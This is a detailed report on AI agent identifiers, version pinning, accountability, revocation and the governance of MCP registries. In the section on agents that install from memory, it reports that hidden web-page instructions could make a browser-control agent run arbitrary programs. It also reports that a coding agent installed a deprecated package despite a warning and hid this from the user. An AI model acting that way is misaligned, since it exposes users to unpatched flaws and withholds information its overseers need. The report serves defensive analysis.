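Locking versions blocks security fixes as well as harmful updates. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of the outdated packages affected security.

A client pinned to an old version can stay exposed to serious security flaws. For example, GitLab lists a flaw in `mcp-pinot-server`, a PyPI package, with the highest possible severity score of 10. The server did not require authentication for a critical function, and the only listed solution is to upgrade to version 3.1.0 or later.

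MCP's own Python software kit has the same problem. Sonatype's *mcp 1.23.2* lists three known high-severity vulnerabilities in the December 2025 release, and its *mcp 1.27.2* still lists one in the May 2026 release. The developers fixed that one in version 1.28.1. It affects a connection method they no longer recommend, so many servers on 1.27.2 are probably safe, but their users would have to check that.

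This delay comes from clients that wait for approval and from locked dependencies, not from immutable releases themselves. If Alice finds a flaw in her weather tool, she can leave 1.4.0 as it is and publish 1.4.1 within the hour. But if 1.4.0 includes an exact version of a cryptography library, a fix to that library doesn't reach her users until she publishes a new release, and she may be away or may have stopped maintaining the tool. If she had declared a range of versions, her users could have received the fix the next time their software rebuilt the environment.

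One compromise is to wait a week or two before adopting new versions of dependencies. William Woodruff recommends this, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, because security companies catch most malicious versions within about a week. Such a rule would have protected FutureSearch, which fetched the malware minutes after its release. Genuine security fixes would need an exception, ideally only when a public vulnerability database confirms the flaw, since attackers can call their own release a security fix.

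Approval has a cost too. A user who had to approve every new set of dependencies for Corelight's drifting server would have answered about three prompts a week for that server alone. Registry entries change less often. Bharti found that a median of 1.47% of servers changed their records per day, so someone with 20 servers could expect

$$20 \times 0.0147 \times 30 \approx 9$$

changed records a month. Most users would see fewer, because a small group of servers makes most of the changes, and users of those servers would see many more.

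Specialists could do this work for everyone. Bharti counted 38.7 changed descriptions a day across the registry in the last month of the study. The registry had about 19,000 servers then and, according to Wang and colleagues, almost 50,000 by late October. At the same rate per server, there would now be about 100 changes a day, which a small team with good software could probably review. Tool definitions would add an unknown amount of work.

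Bharti also tested whether reviewers could save effort by rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about 20% of the later description changes among servers already in the registry, and none among new arrivals. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and regularly reviewing the whole catalogue.

For downloadable tools, each version should probably pin the exact code and dependencies, and the client should decide how quickly to move to the next version. The client could install new dependencies automatically after a short wait, and ask the user only about a new host, a new permission or a changed tool definition. The publisher would still need to be able to withdraw a bad version. For a remote service without attestation, a version can pin only the label and the published metadata, so a client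 shouldn't present it to users as a guarantee about the code.

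## Who should be named as the accountable party?

A pinned version helps an investigator work out which code ran, but a customer who has lost money mainly wants to know whom to hold responsible. Several parties may have contributed to the same agent. All five approaches tie an identifier to a publisher, owner or key holder, but these aren't always the same party.

### One booking, five parties

Suppose Alice writes open-source code for booking hotels. Skylark, a travel company, builds an agent from it and offers the agent at `booking.skylark.example`. Nimbus, a hosting platform, runs the agent on its machines. Acme, a design firm, subscribes to the agent for its staff. Bob, who works at Acme, asks the agent for two nights in Oslo. The agent books 20 nights for €4,000, and the hotel refuses a refund.

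Any of the five could have caused this:

| Party | Role | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Wrote the code | Her code misreads some dates |
| Skylark | Controls the domain and sells the agent | It ignored Alice's fix and kept the old version |
| Nimbus | Hosts the agent | It let an intruder change the agent's instructions |
| Acme | Deploys the agent | It set no spending limit |
| Bob | Uses the agent | He typed "20" instead of "2" |

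The hotel can't see which of these happened. The name it finds depends on the kind of identifier it checks:

| Identifier | Party it leads to |
|---|---|
| MCP Registry entry for Alice's code | Alice's GitHub account |
| Signature on the code | Alice, as holder of the signing key |
| Signature on the Agent Card | Skylark |
| ANS registration | Skylark |
| DNSid ownership record | Skylark, or Acme if Acme signed the record as owner |
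| Name computed from a key | Whoever holds the key, with no name attached |

None of them leads to Nimbus or Bob. This isn't necessarily a fault, because people look up an identifier for different reasons. The hotel wants a party that can pay, which is probably Acme. A researcher who finds the date bug needs Alice, who can fix it for every company that uses her code. If an intruder is making bookings right now, Nimbus can probably stop the agent fastest. A record that gives each party's role would therefore be more useful than one that names a single "accountable party".

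### Attribution and liability

Attribution means using technical evidence to establish who did what, for example that Skylark's key signed the agent's card. Liability means the law makes someone pay. Even perfect attribution wouldn't settle who owes the hotel €4,000, because that also depends on contracts, consumer law and whether anyone was careless.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies and other organisations. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) reviews the legal literature and concludes that existing law can already allocate responsibility for what agents do, but that reliable evidence of who authorised an agent to do what is missing. It cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who argues that contracts should normally settle questions about an agent's authority. It also cites a group of practising lawyers who expect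 courts to look first at the terms of service, which companies will probably write to place as much responsibility as possible on users. Acme's agreement with Skylark could therefore matter more than any signature in deciding who is responsible.

The same paper reports a less reassuring view from Thomas Hardjono of MIT, who counts five parties in a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the startup that offers the payment service and the bank. Hardjono thinks their obligations are unclear by default when software starts the payment. Both views may be right, because a court could divide the loss under existing law, but the parties may not know their shares until it rules.

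### The provider field in ANS

Under the April 2026 draft of ANS, the registration authority gives each registrant a ProviderID. Courtney and colleagues state that this identifies the entity that controls the domain, not the author of the software. In the example, the ProviderID identifies Skylark, and none of the required fields name Alice.

This makes sense for a system built on domain checks, because the authority has verified only who controls the domain. Skylark also chose to offer the agent to the public, whereas Alice may never have heard of Skylark. But someone who reads "provider" as "maker" will ask the wrong party about a bug.

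The field is harder to interpret when a platform registers agents for its customers. Suppose Skylark had no domain of its own for the agent and used `skylark.nimbus.example`. The ProviderID would then identify Nimbus. An optional field, which has since been put on hold, could give the Legal Entity Identifier of Skylark, the tenant. Legal Entity Identifiers are public, so Nimbus could enter any company's. Skylark can show that it agreed by issuing a signed credential that authorises Nimbus to register the agent, but the draft doesn't require one.

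A ProviderID is valid only within one registration authority. If Skylark registered agents with two authorities, it would have two unrelated ProviderIDs, and a customer would need something else to connect them.

### Legal Entity Identifiers

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one organisation. The last two characters are check digits, which catch most typing errors. Anyone can look up the code in a public database to find the organisation's legal name and address. The G20 countries promoted the system after the 2008 financial crisis to make derivatives trading more transparent. Trade Treasury Payments reported that issuers had assigned about 3.05 million LEIs by mid-September 2025.

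An LEI proves nothing about who is using it. GLEIF therefore also offers a verifiable LEI, or vLEI, which is a set of signed credentials. An accredited issuer gives a company a credential for its LEI, and the company's officers receive credentials for their roles. GLEIF now proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential, which an officer would issue to an agent. If Acme used all three, the agent might present this chain to the hotel's payment company:

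```
company    Acme, identified by its LEI
officer    Acme's chief financial officer
mandate    hotel bookings, up to €1,000 each, until 31 December
```

The payment company would check each signature, confirm that Acme hadn't withdrawn the mandate and compare the booking with the mandate's terms. It would reject the €4,000 booking no matter which of the five parties had made the mistake. It would also know that Acme was responsible for any booking under €1,000, or at least that Acme had authorised it.

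A credential alone is not enough to enforce some limits. If Acme set a limit of €5,000 a month, someone would have to keep a running total. GLEIF discusses five candidates for this job, including the company's bank and the company itself, and expects the right choice to depend on the use.

The mandate is still a proposal. Its exact format isn't settled, and payment companies have no standard interface for checking it. GLEIF also hasn't decided whether an agent with a mandate may pass part of its authority to another agent.

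GLEIF argues that this approach avoids having to define a lasting identity for the agent itself, which may be hard because agents consist of many parts that keep changing. A business partner may need to know only who authorised the agent and within what limits. The argument is convincing for payments, but the approach doesn't help a researcher who has found a bug in Alice's code and needs to warn every company that runs it. A release identifier is better for that purpose.

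### What an LEI costs and whom it leaves out

An LEI usually costs about $50 to $100 a year, and the holder must renew it annually. A company that makes large payments can easily afford that, but it is fairly expensive for a hobbyist with a free weather tool. The verifiable form takes more work because the issuer has to check the company's representatives as well as its registration.

Checking the credentials also takes computing time. GLEIF considers consumer purchases such as taxi rides and groceries, of which it assumes 28 million a day in the United States. If the verifier has recently fetched the keys and revocation records, a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond, so

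$$28{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001\ \text{s} = 28{,}000\ \text{s}$$

or less than eight hours on one server. If it has to fetch everything again each time, GLEIF estimates several seconds per chain. At five seconds, the same purchases would keep about 1,600 servers busy all day. Saving earlier results avoids most of this work, but a saved result may miss a recent withdrawal.

GLEIF warns that checking could cost as much as a very small payment. That seems to apply only to payments of a fraction of a cent. On a server that costs $1 an hour, five seconds of computing cost about 0.14 cents, while the average payment in GLEIF's example of agent purchases was 39 cents. A delay of several seconds would probably be a bigger nuisance than the cost.

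A more serious limit is that the system covers organisations, not private individuals. Alice therefore can't get an LEI, although sole traders sometimes can. A developer who publishes under a pseudonym can't get one without revealing their real name, because the record is public. Much of the software that agents use comes from such people. If clients refused every tool without an LEI, they would exclude many honest publishers, while a dishonest one could still register a company and get an LEI.

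Most businesses don't have an LEI either. Adoption was high in derivatives trading because regulators required it, and a voluntary scheme for agents may not spread in the same way. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, Kech (2026) argues for extending the system to agents, but Kech is GLEIF's chief executive.

### An identifier for AI scientists

A small system for academic publishing already names the human operator. In *AICID*, Vidal and Monperrus (2026) propose identifiers for AI systems that write research papers, and they have put an early prototype online. They model the system on ORCID, which has given more than 25 million identifiers to human researchers. Their motivating case is Project Rachel, an AI identity that published more than a dozen papers, was cited, and was invited to review another paper. Vidal and Monperrus took part in that project.

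An AICID looks like this, with a public record behind it:

```
AICID-5282-9748-4313-4513
name and type of agent
base model and version
human operator, with ORCID
papers, datasets and software
```

Every AICID must link to at least one human ORCID, and the operator has to log in with that ORCID to create the AICID. This way, a journal knows whom to contact if a paper turns out to contain invented data. Neither the AI nor the company that made the model is the accountable party.

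The operator also decides what counts as the same AI scientist. One operator may create a new AICID whenever a new model comes out, and another may keep the old one because the change made little difference to the work. This is practical, but two papers with the same AICID may come from different models. A reader who wants to know which model wrote a paper needs the version recorded at the time.

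The link to a human is only as reliable as ORCID's checks. An email confirmation can be enough to register, and Vidal and Monperrus report that AI identities have obtained identifiers on older systems meant for people. They also suggest that journals could use a declared AICID to reject papers by AI authors automatically. Operators who wanted to publish in those journals would then have a good reason not to declare one.

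### The people behind agents

Naming the operator or the user can expose someone who has done nothing wrong. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines a person who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that receives those instructions learns much more than one that records visits to its website. Flanagan, who works on digital identity standards, is particularly worried about identifiers that let separate services connect one person's activities.

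An identifier reveals less about a user when more people share it. If 100,000 people use the same release of Skylark's agent, the release identifier reveals almost nothing about Bob. But if Bob runs a personal agent at `agent.bob.example`, every service it visits sees the same name, so the services can compare records. Registering that agent in ANS would also put its name permanently in a public log. Courtney and colleagues include optional encryption that hides the agent's host name from people watching the network, but not from the services the agent visits.

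Flanagan accepts that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent. But a service can often confirm that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave the permission.

One option is to use a different pseudonym for each service. Bob's agent could create one key for the airline and another for the hotel, so the two companies couldn't match their records by key. But separate keys achieve little if Bob gives both companies the same email address or payment card, because they could match their records on those details instead.

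Another way is to use a credential that discloses only one fact. Suppose Acme has authorised the agent to spend up to €5,000 and the room costs €300. With a suitable cryptographic proof, the agent can show that its limit is at least €300 without revealing the limit. GLEIF describes this as separating what others can verify from what they can see. GLEIF's own mandate chain reveals more in its basic form, because it includes the credential of the officer who issued the mandate. The hotel's payment company would therefore learn who that officer is, even though it may not need to know.

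A third way is a pseudonym that an authority can lift. GLEIF gives the example of zERC20, a system for private cryptocurrency transfers. In a planned release, the operator will be able to answer a legally binding request by giving investigators a "view key", which lets them reconstruct one account's payments without the holder's consent while other accounts stay private. People connected with zERC20 helped write the paper, which came out before the feature was available.

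Liftable pseudonyms are probably the best reply to the liability argument, since they let a victim find the responsible person when necessary. But they also create a party that can unmask everyone. Users have to trust that party to resist improper requests and keep intruders out, and even a legally binding request can come from a government that persecutes its critics.

For many consumer agents, a simpler arrangement may be enough. Skylark could put its own name on the agent and keep a private record of which customer made each request. The hotel would complain to Skylark, and a court could order Skylark to identify the customer. This needs no new cryptography, though Skylark would see everything its customers asked for. The arrangement doesn't suit people who run their own agents, because they have no company that could be named in their place.

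### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, except where this is obvious and for some law enforcement systems. The obligation has applied since 2 August 2026. The article is narrower than Courtney and colleagues suggest when they write that it requires "identity disclosure" and that regulation is moving towards mandatory, verifiable agent identity.

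The European Commission's interpretation in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) goes further, requiring an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If Skylark's agent emailed a receptionist at the hotel, it would have to disclose both. The guidelines don't specify whether someone in Bob's position should be named or whether Acme's name is enough. The person in Flanagan's example has no company to name, so the rule could require disclosing what they wanted to keep private.

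The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines exclude background calls between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person, so an invoicing agent that dealt only with a payment agent would often fall outside Article 50. Yet ANS was designed mainly for this kind of exchange between agents.

The guidelines also don't require a signature, a version number or a registry. Providers can choose how to inform people. The European Commission mentions verifiable credentials as one option and suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold them. But machine-readable marks that people can't perceive aren't enough, so a signed Agent Card wouldn't satisfy the rule unless the agent also told the receptionist.

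The Act assigns its duties by role, and the roles don't match the fields in any of the identifier schemes. Skylark is the provider and has the duty to inform people, because it offers the agent under its own name. Acme is the deployer, because it decides whether to use the agent and for what purpose. Bob isn't a separate deployer, since he acts under his employer's instructions. Nimbus appears to be neither provider nor deployer as long as it only supplies the machines. Alice has no duty under Article 50 if she published only a component. If she released a complete agent, the Act's exemption for open-source software wouldn't cover her, even if she gave the agent away.

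### What NIST has published

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far asked questions about agent identity without setting requirements. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asks how organisations should identify and control agents that can access their systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. This question mostly concerns a company's own agents, and it is easier than the hotel's problem because the company already knows who runs them.

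NIST also launched a broader programme on agent standards that month, covering identity and security. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has released a summary of the comments, and a project to demonstrate identity methods in practice is still at the planning stage. Even a finished NIST guide would normally be voluntary for private companies, unless a law or contract required them to follow it.

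## How can an identifier be withdrawn?

Naming an accountable party helps most if that party can stop people from using a component that has gone wrong. Suppose Alice discovers that a thief has copied her signing key and released a harmful version 1.5.0 of her weather tool. She could do four different things, which people often lump together as "taking it down":

| Act | What it does | What it leaves in place |
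|---|---|---|
| Deprecating a version | Warns users and suggests another version | The version, which still installs and runs |
| Revoking a key or certificate | Announces that nobody should trust it any more | Installed copies, and clients that don't check |
| Removing a listing | Hides the tool from searches | The package, and entries in other catalogues |
| Erasing a record | Deletes the name, description and history | Copies that other people kept |

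Alice needs to revoke the key, because if she only hid the listing, the thief could still use it to sign version 1.5.1 and distribute that version somewhere else. Revoking the key leaves the harmful package on npm, so she also has to get the package removed. Deprecation would be too weak for 1.5.0, though it suits an old version with an ordinary bug.

She also signed older releases, such as 1.4.0, with the stolen key, so a client that rejects everything signed with that key will reject them too. If a transparency log shows that a release's signature existed before the theft, clients can still accept that release.

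The April draft of ANS doesn't make this distinction for the keys that registration authorities use to sign log events. Courtney and colleagues write that old signatures remain valid after such a key expires, but not after it is revoked. Read literally, this rule would mean that revoking one stolen key invalidates every honest registration the authority had signed with it, even though the log could show which ones came before the theft.

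### Why web certificates are getting shorter

Certificate authorities for websites have tried three ways of dealing with stolen keys. The oldest is the revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates that browsers should reject. These lists can get long. In 2014, after researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that could expose web servers' private keys, one authority's list grew from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes. A browser that keeps its copy of a list for several days will also miss newer revocations.

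With an online status check, the browser queries the authority about a single certificate. This slows the connection and reveals to the authority which site the person is visiting. If no response arrived, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise a fault at the authority would have cut people off from thousands of sites. But an attacker who can intercept someone's connection to a website can usually block the status check too, and most browsers would then accept a revoked certificate.

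A short-lived certificate avoids the need to tell anyone anything, because it soon expires by itself. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted a plan to cut the maximum lifetime in stages. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, Apple made the proposal. Google had earlier promoted a limit of 90 days, but voted for Apple's plan. Helme, in *shorter certificates are coming*, gives the dates:

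| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The last column assumes that the theft happens at a random point in the certificate's life and that no browser detects the revocation. Even 23.5 days is far too long for an agent that makes payments, so these limits reduce the need for revocation but don't remove it.

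The limits apply to an ANS agent's server certificate but not to its identity certificate, which comes from a private authority. An example registration in the April draft lasts seven months.

### How 25 hours of exposure add up

Suppose that an intruder changes the DNS record of the supplier's invoicing agent so that it points to a malicious site. Under the April draft's targets, a monitor should detect the change within 24 hours, and the private authority should publish a revocation within five minutes. If clients then keep the old status for an hour, the total is

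$$24\ \text{h} + 5\ \text{min} + 1\ \text{h} = 25\ \text{h}\ 5\ \text{min}$$

The hour is an assumption, but the draft's example DNS records have the same cache time.

If the monitor checks once a day and the intruder strikes at a random moment, detection takes 12 hours on average. A client will on average be halfway through its hour, so the average exposure is about 12 hours and 35 minutes. If the supplier notices the break-in immediately and requests the revocation itself, the exposure is at most 65 minutes.

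Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from detection. Cutting the cache time from an hour to five minutes would save 55 minutes, whereas checking the DNS every hour could save up to 23 hours. For 100,000 agents with two records each, hourly checks would take about 56 lookups a second, a light load for DNS servers, so the 24-hour target seems needlessly slow.

The total also leaves out the time that people and software take to decide. To stop a malicious monitor from shutting down honest agents, the registration authority has to wait for reports from several monitors and then repeat the check itself. Courtney and colleagues set no time limit for these steps.

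Even then, the authority begins with a suppression, which it can reverse. Search services that follow the log remove the suppressed agent from their results, but this doesn't help a payment agent that already has the supplier's address.

If the supplier revokes version 1.0.0 but keeps 1.1.0 active, the server certificate that both versions share and its DNS record stay in place, so a client that stops checking at the Bronze or Silver level won't detect the revocation.

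### Revocation in a permanent log

Nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log, so the authority records a revocation by adding another entry. For the supplier's agent, the log might contain:

```
entry 5       5 March    AGENT_REGISTERED   v1.0.0
entry 9214    20 March   AGENT_REVOKED      v1.0.0
```

A deprecation also gets an entry, so that customers know to move to another version. Revocation and expiry are final, so the supplier would have to register a new version to return.

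The inclusion proof for entry 5 is still valid after March 20, because entry 5 is still in the log. A client that checked only this proof would accept a revoked agent, so it must also check whether a later entry has changed the agent's status. The absence of such an entry is harder to prove, because an ordinary log of this kind has no short proof that an entry doesn't exist. The client has to trust the operator's answer or search the log itself. The short-lived status token in the newer ANS specification helps a little, since a false answer would carry the operator's signature and a date.

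A permanent log can conflict with laws that let people demand the erasure of their personal data, as the EU's data protection law does in many circumstances. A company's domain name is rarely a problem, but suppose Alice registers a personal agent at `agent.alice-jones.example` and later wants all trace of it erased. Its ANS entry contains the host name, and removing that would break the log's proofs.

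The operator could instead log only a digest of the personal details mixed with a random number, and keep the details in an ordinary database. To meet Alice's request, the operator would delete the details and the random number. The proofs would still work, and nobody could recover her name from the digest by guessing. Without the random number, anyone could hash likely names and compare the results with the digest. Whether the digest still counts as personal data is a legal question that may depend on whether anyone can still link it to her. This design would make the log less useful to a supplier that watches it for false registrations under its own domain, because a search for the domain would find nothing.

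### Left-pad

Erasing a component can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In March 2016, npm took the package name `kik` from the programmer Azer Koçulu and gave it to the messaging company Kik, which wanted it. In protest, Koçulu unpublished more than 250 packages, including `left-pad`, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of text. Thousands of projects depended on `left-pad`, many of them indirectly and without their developers knowing, and their builds began to fail.

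Another developer soon published a replacement under the same name, but many projects required the exact version that had been removed. npm restored the original after about two hours.

Afterwards, npm restricted unpublishing. Publishers can now remove a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have few downloads and a single owner. The replacement's author meant well, but the limits are also needed because an attacker could take a name freed by deletion and send harmful code to everyone who still requests it.

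### What the MCP Registry now allows

Whether Alice can delete her weather server from the MCP Registry depends on what she means by "delete". In MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the answer to whether publishers can delete or unpublish a server is "Currently, no", and the MCP Registry's answer was the same in November 2026. But in February, the developers had added a command that lets publishers mark a server as deleted:

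```
mcp-publisher status io.github.alice/weather-server 1.5.0 \
  --status deleted --message "Malicious. Use 1.5.1."
```

The status can be "active", "deprecated" or "deleted", and Alice can change it for one version or for all of them. A deleted server disappears from the normal list, but publishers can't erase its record, and anyone can still retrieve it by asking for deleted entries. The FAQ is out of date on whether publishers can remove a listing.

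The maintainers use the same status when they take down a server, for example because it contains malware. The MCP Registry keeps these records available too, except in extreme cases, such as when the description itself is illegal. According to the MCP Registry's *Admin Operations*, moderators usually scrub content only where the law requires it.

A "deleted" status is harder to interpret when it covers both retired tools and harmful ones. The MCP Registry's guidance to catalogues is that "deleted" typically means spam, malware or illegal content, so a publisher who retires an old tool could be suspected of abuse. The accompanying explanation is free text, which a program can't interpret reliably.

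Publishers can also reverse any status change, which helps them correct mistakes. But someone who stole Alice's account could reactivate a version she had just deleted. The published rules include no exception for servers that the maintainers removed, so a malware publisher might be able to restore its own entry.

Deletion also frees the server's web address for use in another entry. In *fix*, stationeros (2026) proposed writing this rule into the registry's code, but a reviewer replied that the code already worked that way. The addresses of active and deprecated servers stay reserved. Because the registry doesn't check who controls an address, Mallory could presumably list a bank's server first and block the bank's own entry until the maintainers deleted Mallory's.

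A change in the official registry then has to reach the catalogues that copy it. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, an engineer from NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET, raised this problem early in the project. Under Model Context Protocol, catalogues should fetch updates, including deletions, about once an hour. Marking a server as deleted may therefore protect users better than erasing its record, since a catalogue that fetched only changed records might not detect the erasure. But each catalogue's operator decides whether to hide the server, and none of this removes copies that people have already installed.

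### Agents that install from memory

An agent that never consults a registry won't see a notice posted there. In November, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) described a study by Glow Labs, a security company's research team. The researchers reviewed transcripts of real sessions in which a coding agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

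In one example, a developer wanted an MCP server for GitHub. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic, whose repository carries a notice that it will get no security updates. The researchers found the same behavior in several coding products and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The 98% covers only sessions with a deprecated server. It shows where the names came from in those sessions, but doesn't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers, and Zorz doesn't give the number of sessions. The download count suggests that the problem isn't small. The deprecated packages had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm after July 2025, and five were among npm's 100 most popular MCP packages. But one automated system can download the same package thousands of times, so there were probably far fewer users than downloads.

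The researchers found four high-severity flaws in some of these packages, the worst in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent start any program on the user's machine instead of the browser. The maintainers replied that they had archived the code in May 2025 and wouldn't fix it. Nobody had yet seen an attack that used these flaws.

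A warning may not be enough even when the agent reads it. npm shows a warning to anyone who installs a deprecated package, but the installation continues. In one of Glow's sessions, the agent checked npm, read that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

The most practical remedy is probably for the software around the model to check each package's status before installation and refuse deprecated ones unless the user insists. This check doesn't depend on what the model remembers or how it weighs a warning. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, points out that every maker of such software would have to add it, and that it should also cover servers people have already installed. Cohen thinks retraining models to forget old names is too expensive to be likely. Cohen also thinks only fixing the bugs would protect people who keep using the old servers, but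 that needs a maintainer.

### Expired domains

Sometimes a publisher gives up a host name without withdrawing the identifiers that use it. In *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), the security firm OX Security reports that it analyzed 15,465 listed MCP servers, which used 5,095 different host names. About 117 of the host names (2.3%) no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

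OX's article gives the number of registries as five, while Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names three. Either way, six in 5,095 is only about one in 850, but an attacker could have bought all six for at most $72 a year and then received requests from every agent still set up to use those servers.

Beyond that traffic, the new owner's gains depend on how the publisher identified the component. Suppose that Mallory buys example.com after the company that held it lets it lapse:

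| Approach | What Mallory gains | What Mallory lacks |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | The right to publish updates under `com.example` | The company's package accounts |
| Signing by the publisher | The place where new users fetch the key | The old key, so clients that pinned it will refuse Mallory's tools |
| ANS | The right to register new versions | The old registrations, once the authority notices the change |
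| DNSid | The right to publish a new record under the same name | The old keys, and so the old history |
| `did:web` | The name and the document that lists its keys | The old key, but clients will accept a new one |
| Name from a key or content | Nothing beyond the old web address | The name |

The company's accounts may not stay safe for long. If the company registered its npm account with an example.com email address, Mallory can receive mail sent to that address and may be able to reset the password.

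ANS has the most detailed rules for this situation. The authority must revoke the old registrations if the domain check keeps failing or if a different provider registers a version under the same host. The draft also has a monitor check the registrar's records for a new owner, although many registrars hide their customers' names. A scoring service that rated agents by domain name alone could still give Mallory the previous owner's good reputation.

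The old owner can also be a risk, because a company that sells its domain may still hold a valid certificate for it, for up to 200 days under the current rules. The certificate plan also helps by shortening the period for which an authority can rely on an earlier domain check, eventually from 398 days to 10.

### Who may revoke, and how they could abuse it

The publisher usually has the best claim to withdraw a component, because it knows which releases are its own. But a thief with the publisher's credentials can withdraw them too. Under the April ANS draft, the agent's host signs revocation requests and a revocation is permanent, so a thief could shut down every version of an agent that customers depend on.

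The rule about a new provider could make this worse. An intruder who controlled the supplier's DNS for a few minutes could pass the domain check and register a version. The authority would then apparently have to revoke the supplier's real registrations. A waiting period, with a message to the old provider, would reduce that risk but also give a genuine thief more time.

A registry can act when the publisher is dishonest or unreachable, as ClawHub did with the 23 squatting plugins. It can also make a mistake, favour its own products or act on a competitor's false reports. Its owner can close the service. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* (2026), Google ended support for listing and managing MCP servers through that registry on July 30, 2026. The servers remained available by another route.

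Courts can order a registry, registrar or hosting company in their country to disable an identifier. This gives victims a remedy against a publisher who refuses to cooperate, but it can also affect people who did nothing wrong. In February 2011, US authorities trying to shut down a few sites seized `mooo.com`, a domain that many unrelated people shared. For a few days, about 84,000 sites displayed a notice about child abuse images. A similar order against a hosting platform's domain could disable the agents of all its customers.

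Only Alice can revoke a name computed from her key, and she needs the key to sign an announcement that it is unsafe. If a thief copies the key and she then loses her only copy, she can no longer sign one. She could prepare by signing a revocation in advance and storing it somewhere other than her computer. Clients would need to know where to look for it.

It seems sensible to make temporary suspension easy and permanent revocation hard. A registry with good evidence against a component could block it for a day or two while the publisher has a chance to reply. This would protect people only if clients refused suspended components, which ANS's suppression doesn't ensure.

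### Measuring whether revocation works

A registry could test its own system with a harmless tool. It would ask volunteers to install the tool, revoke it without warning, and record how many clients still ran it an hour, a day and a week later. It could then repeat the test while blocking some clients' access to the status service, to see whether they refused the tool or carried on. Measuring each stage separately would also help:

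$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{publish}} + T_{\text{copy}} + T_{\text{cache}}$$

Here $T_{\text{copy}}$ is the time a revocation takes to reach other catalogues. The ANS calculation has no figures for $T_{\text{decide}}$ or $T_{\text{copy}}$, and either could be longer than the whole 25 hours.

The registry should also count wrongful revocations and measure how long it takes to restore the affected components, because a registry that blocked everything on the first complaint would score well on speed. To learn how often coding agents ignore a withdrawal, researchers would need to sample all installations, not just those with a deprecated server.

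Many servers stop working, which makes it harder to judge whether publishers withdraw them properly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four searches for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one search had disappeared within three days. Some of these may still have been running but missed, since the number of servers found per search ranged from 72 to 464. The random-draw study also reports on an attempt to start 400 servers from the registry, once each and without repairs. Failure to start was the most common reason for excluding a server.

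A client that gets no answer can't tell whether the publisher has retired the server or is restarting it. Researchers could check what share of servers unreachable for a month still have the status "active". If most do, clients can't treat that status as evidence that anyone still maintains the server.

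## Who should run the registries?

A registry that can suspend a harmful tool can also suspend a harmless one. If a competitor falsely reports Alice's weather tool as malware and the registry takes it down, Alice will want to know who made the decision, under which rules, and whether anyone else can overturn it.

Who should run the registries depends on how they are organised. A single root authority could set the rules for every name. Several registries could each run their own part and accept one another's names, which is called federation. There could also be no registry, and people would make their own names from keys or content.

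| Task | One root | Federated registries | No registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocates names | The root, or registrars it approves | Each registry, in its own part | Anyone, for themselves |
| Settles disputes | The root | Each registry, or a shared panel | Nobody |
| Sets fees | The root | Each registry, perhaps under a shared limit | Nobody, though a blockchain may charge for transactions |
| Removes malware | The root, for everyone at once | Each registry, from its own list | Each client, for its own user |
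| Hears appeals | The root itself, or a court | A shared body if there is one, or a court | Nobody |

Real systems mix these. The DNS has one root, which ICANN coordinates, but separate companies run ".com" and the other endings.

### The MCP Registry's working group

A working group runs the official MCP Registry. Under the charter that Model Context Protocol adopted in April 2026, the group had two leads and two other members, and met for 30 minutes a week. The registry had almost 50,000 servers by late October, too many for the group to review individually.

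The group therefore moderates lightly. It builds moderation tools and lets users report bad entries, but its charter rules out ranking servers or choosing between them for users. The leads can close proposals themselves if they give written reasons, but changes to the specification also need approval from the protocol's core maintainers. The charter's list of decision rights doesn't include takedowns or appeals, so Alice would presumably have to ask the people who removed her tool to reconsider.

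One of the two leads works for PulseMCP, which runs its own directory of MCP servers, and the other works for Stacklok, which sells software for running such servers. The rule against ranking gives them less opportunity to favour their employers' products.

### The ANS committee and the domain companies

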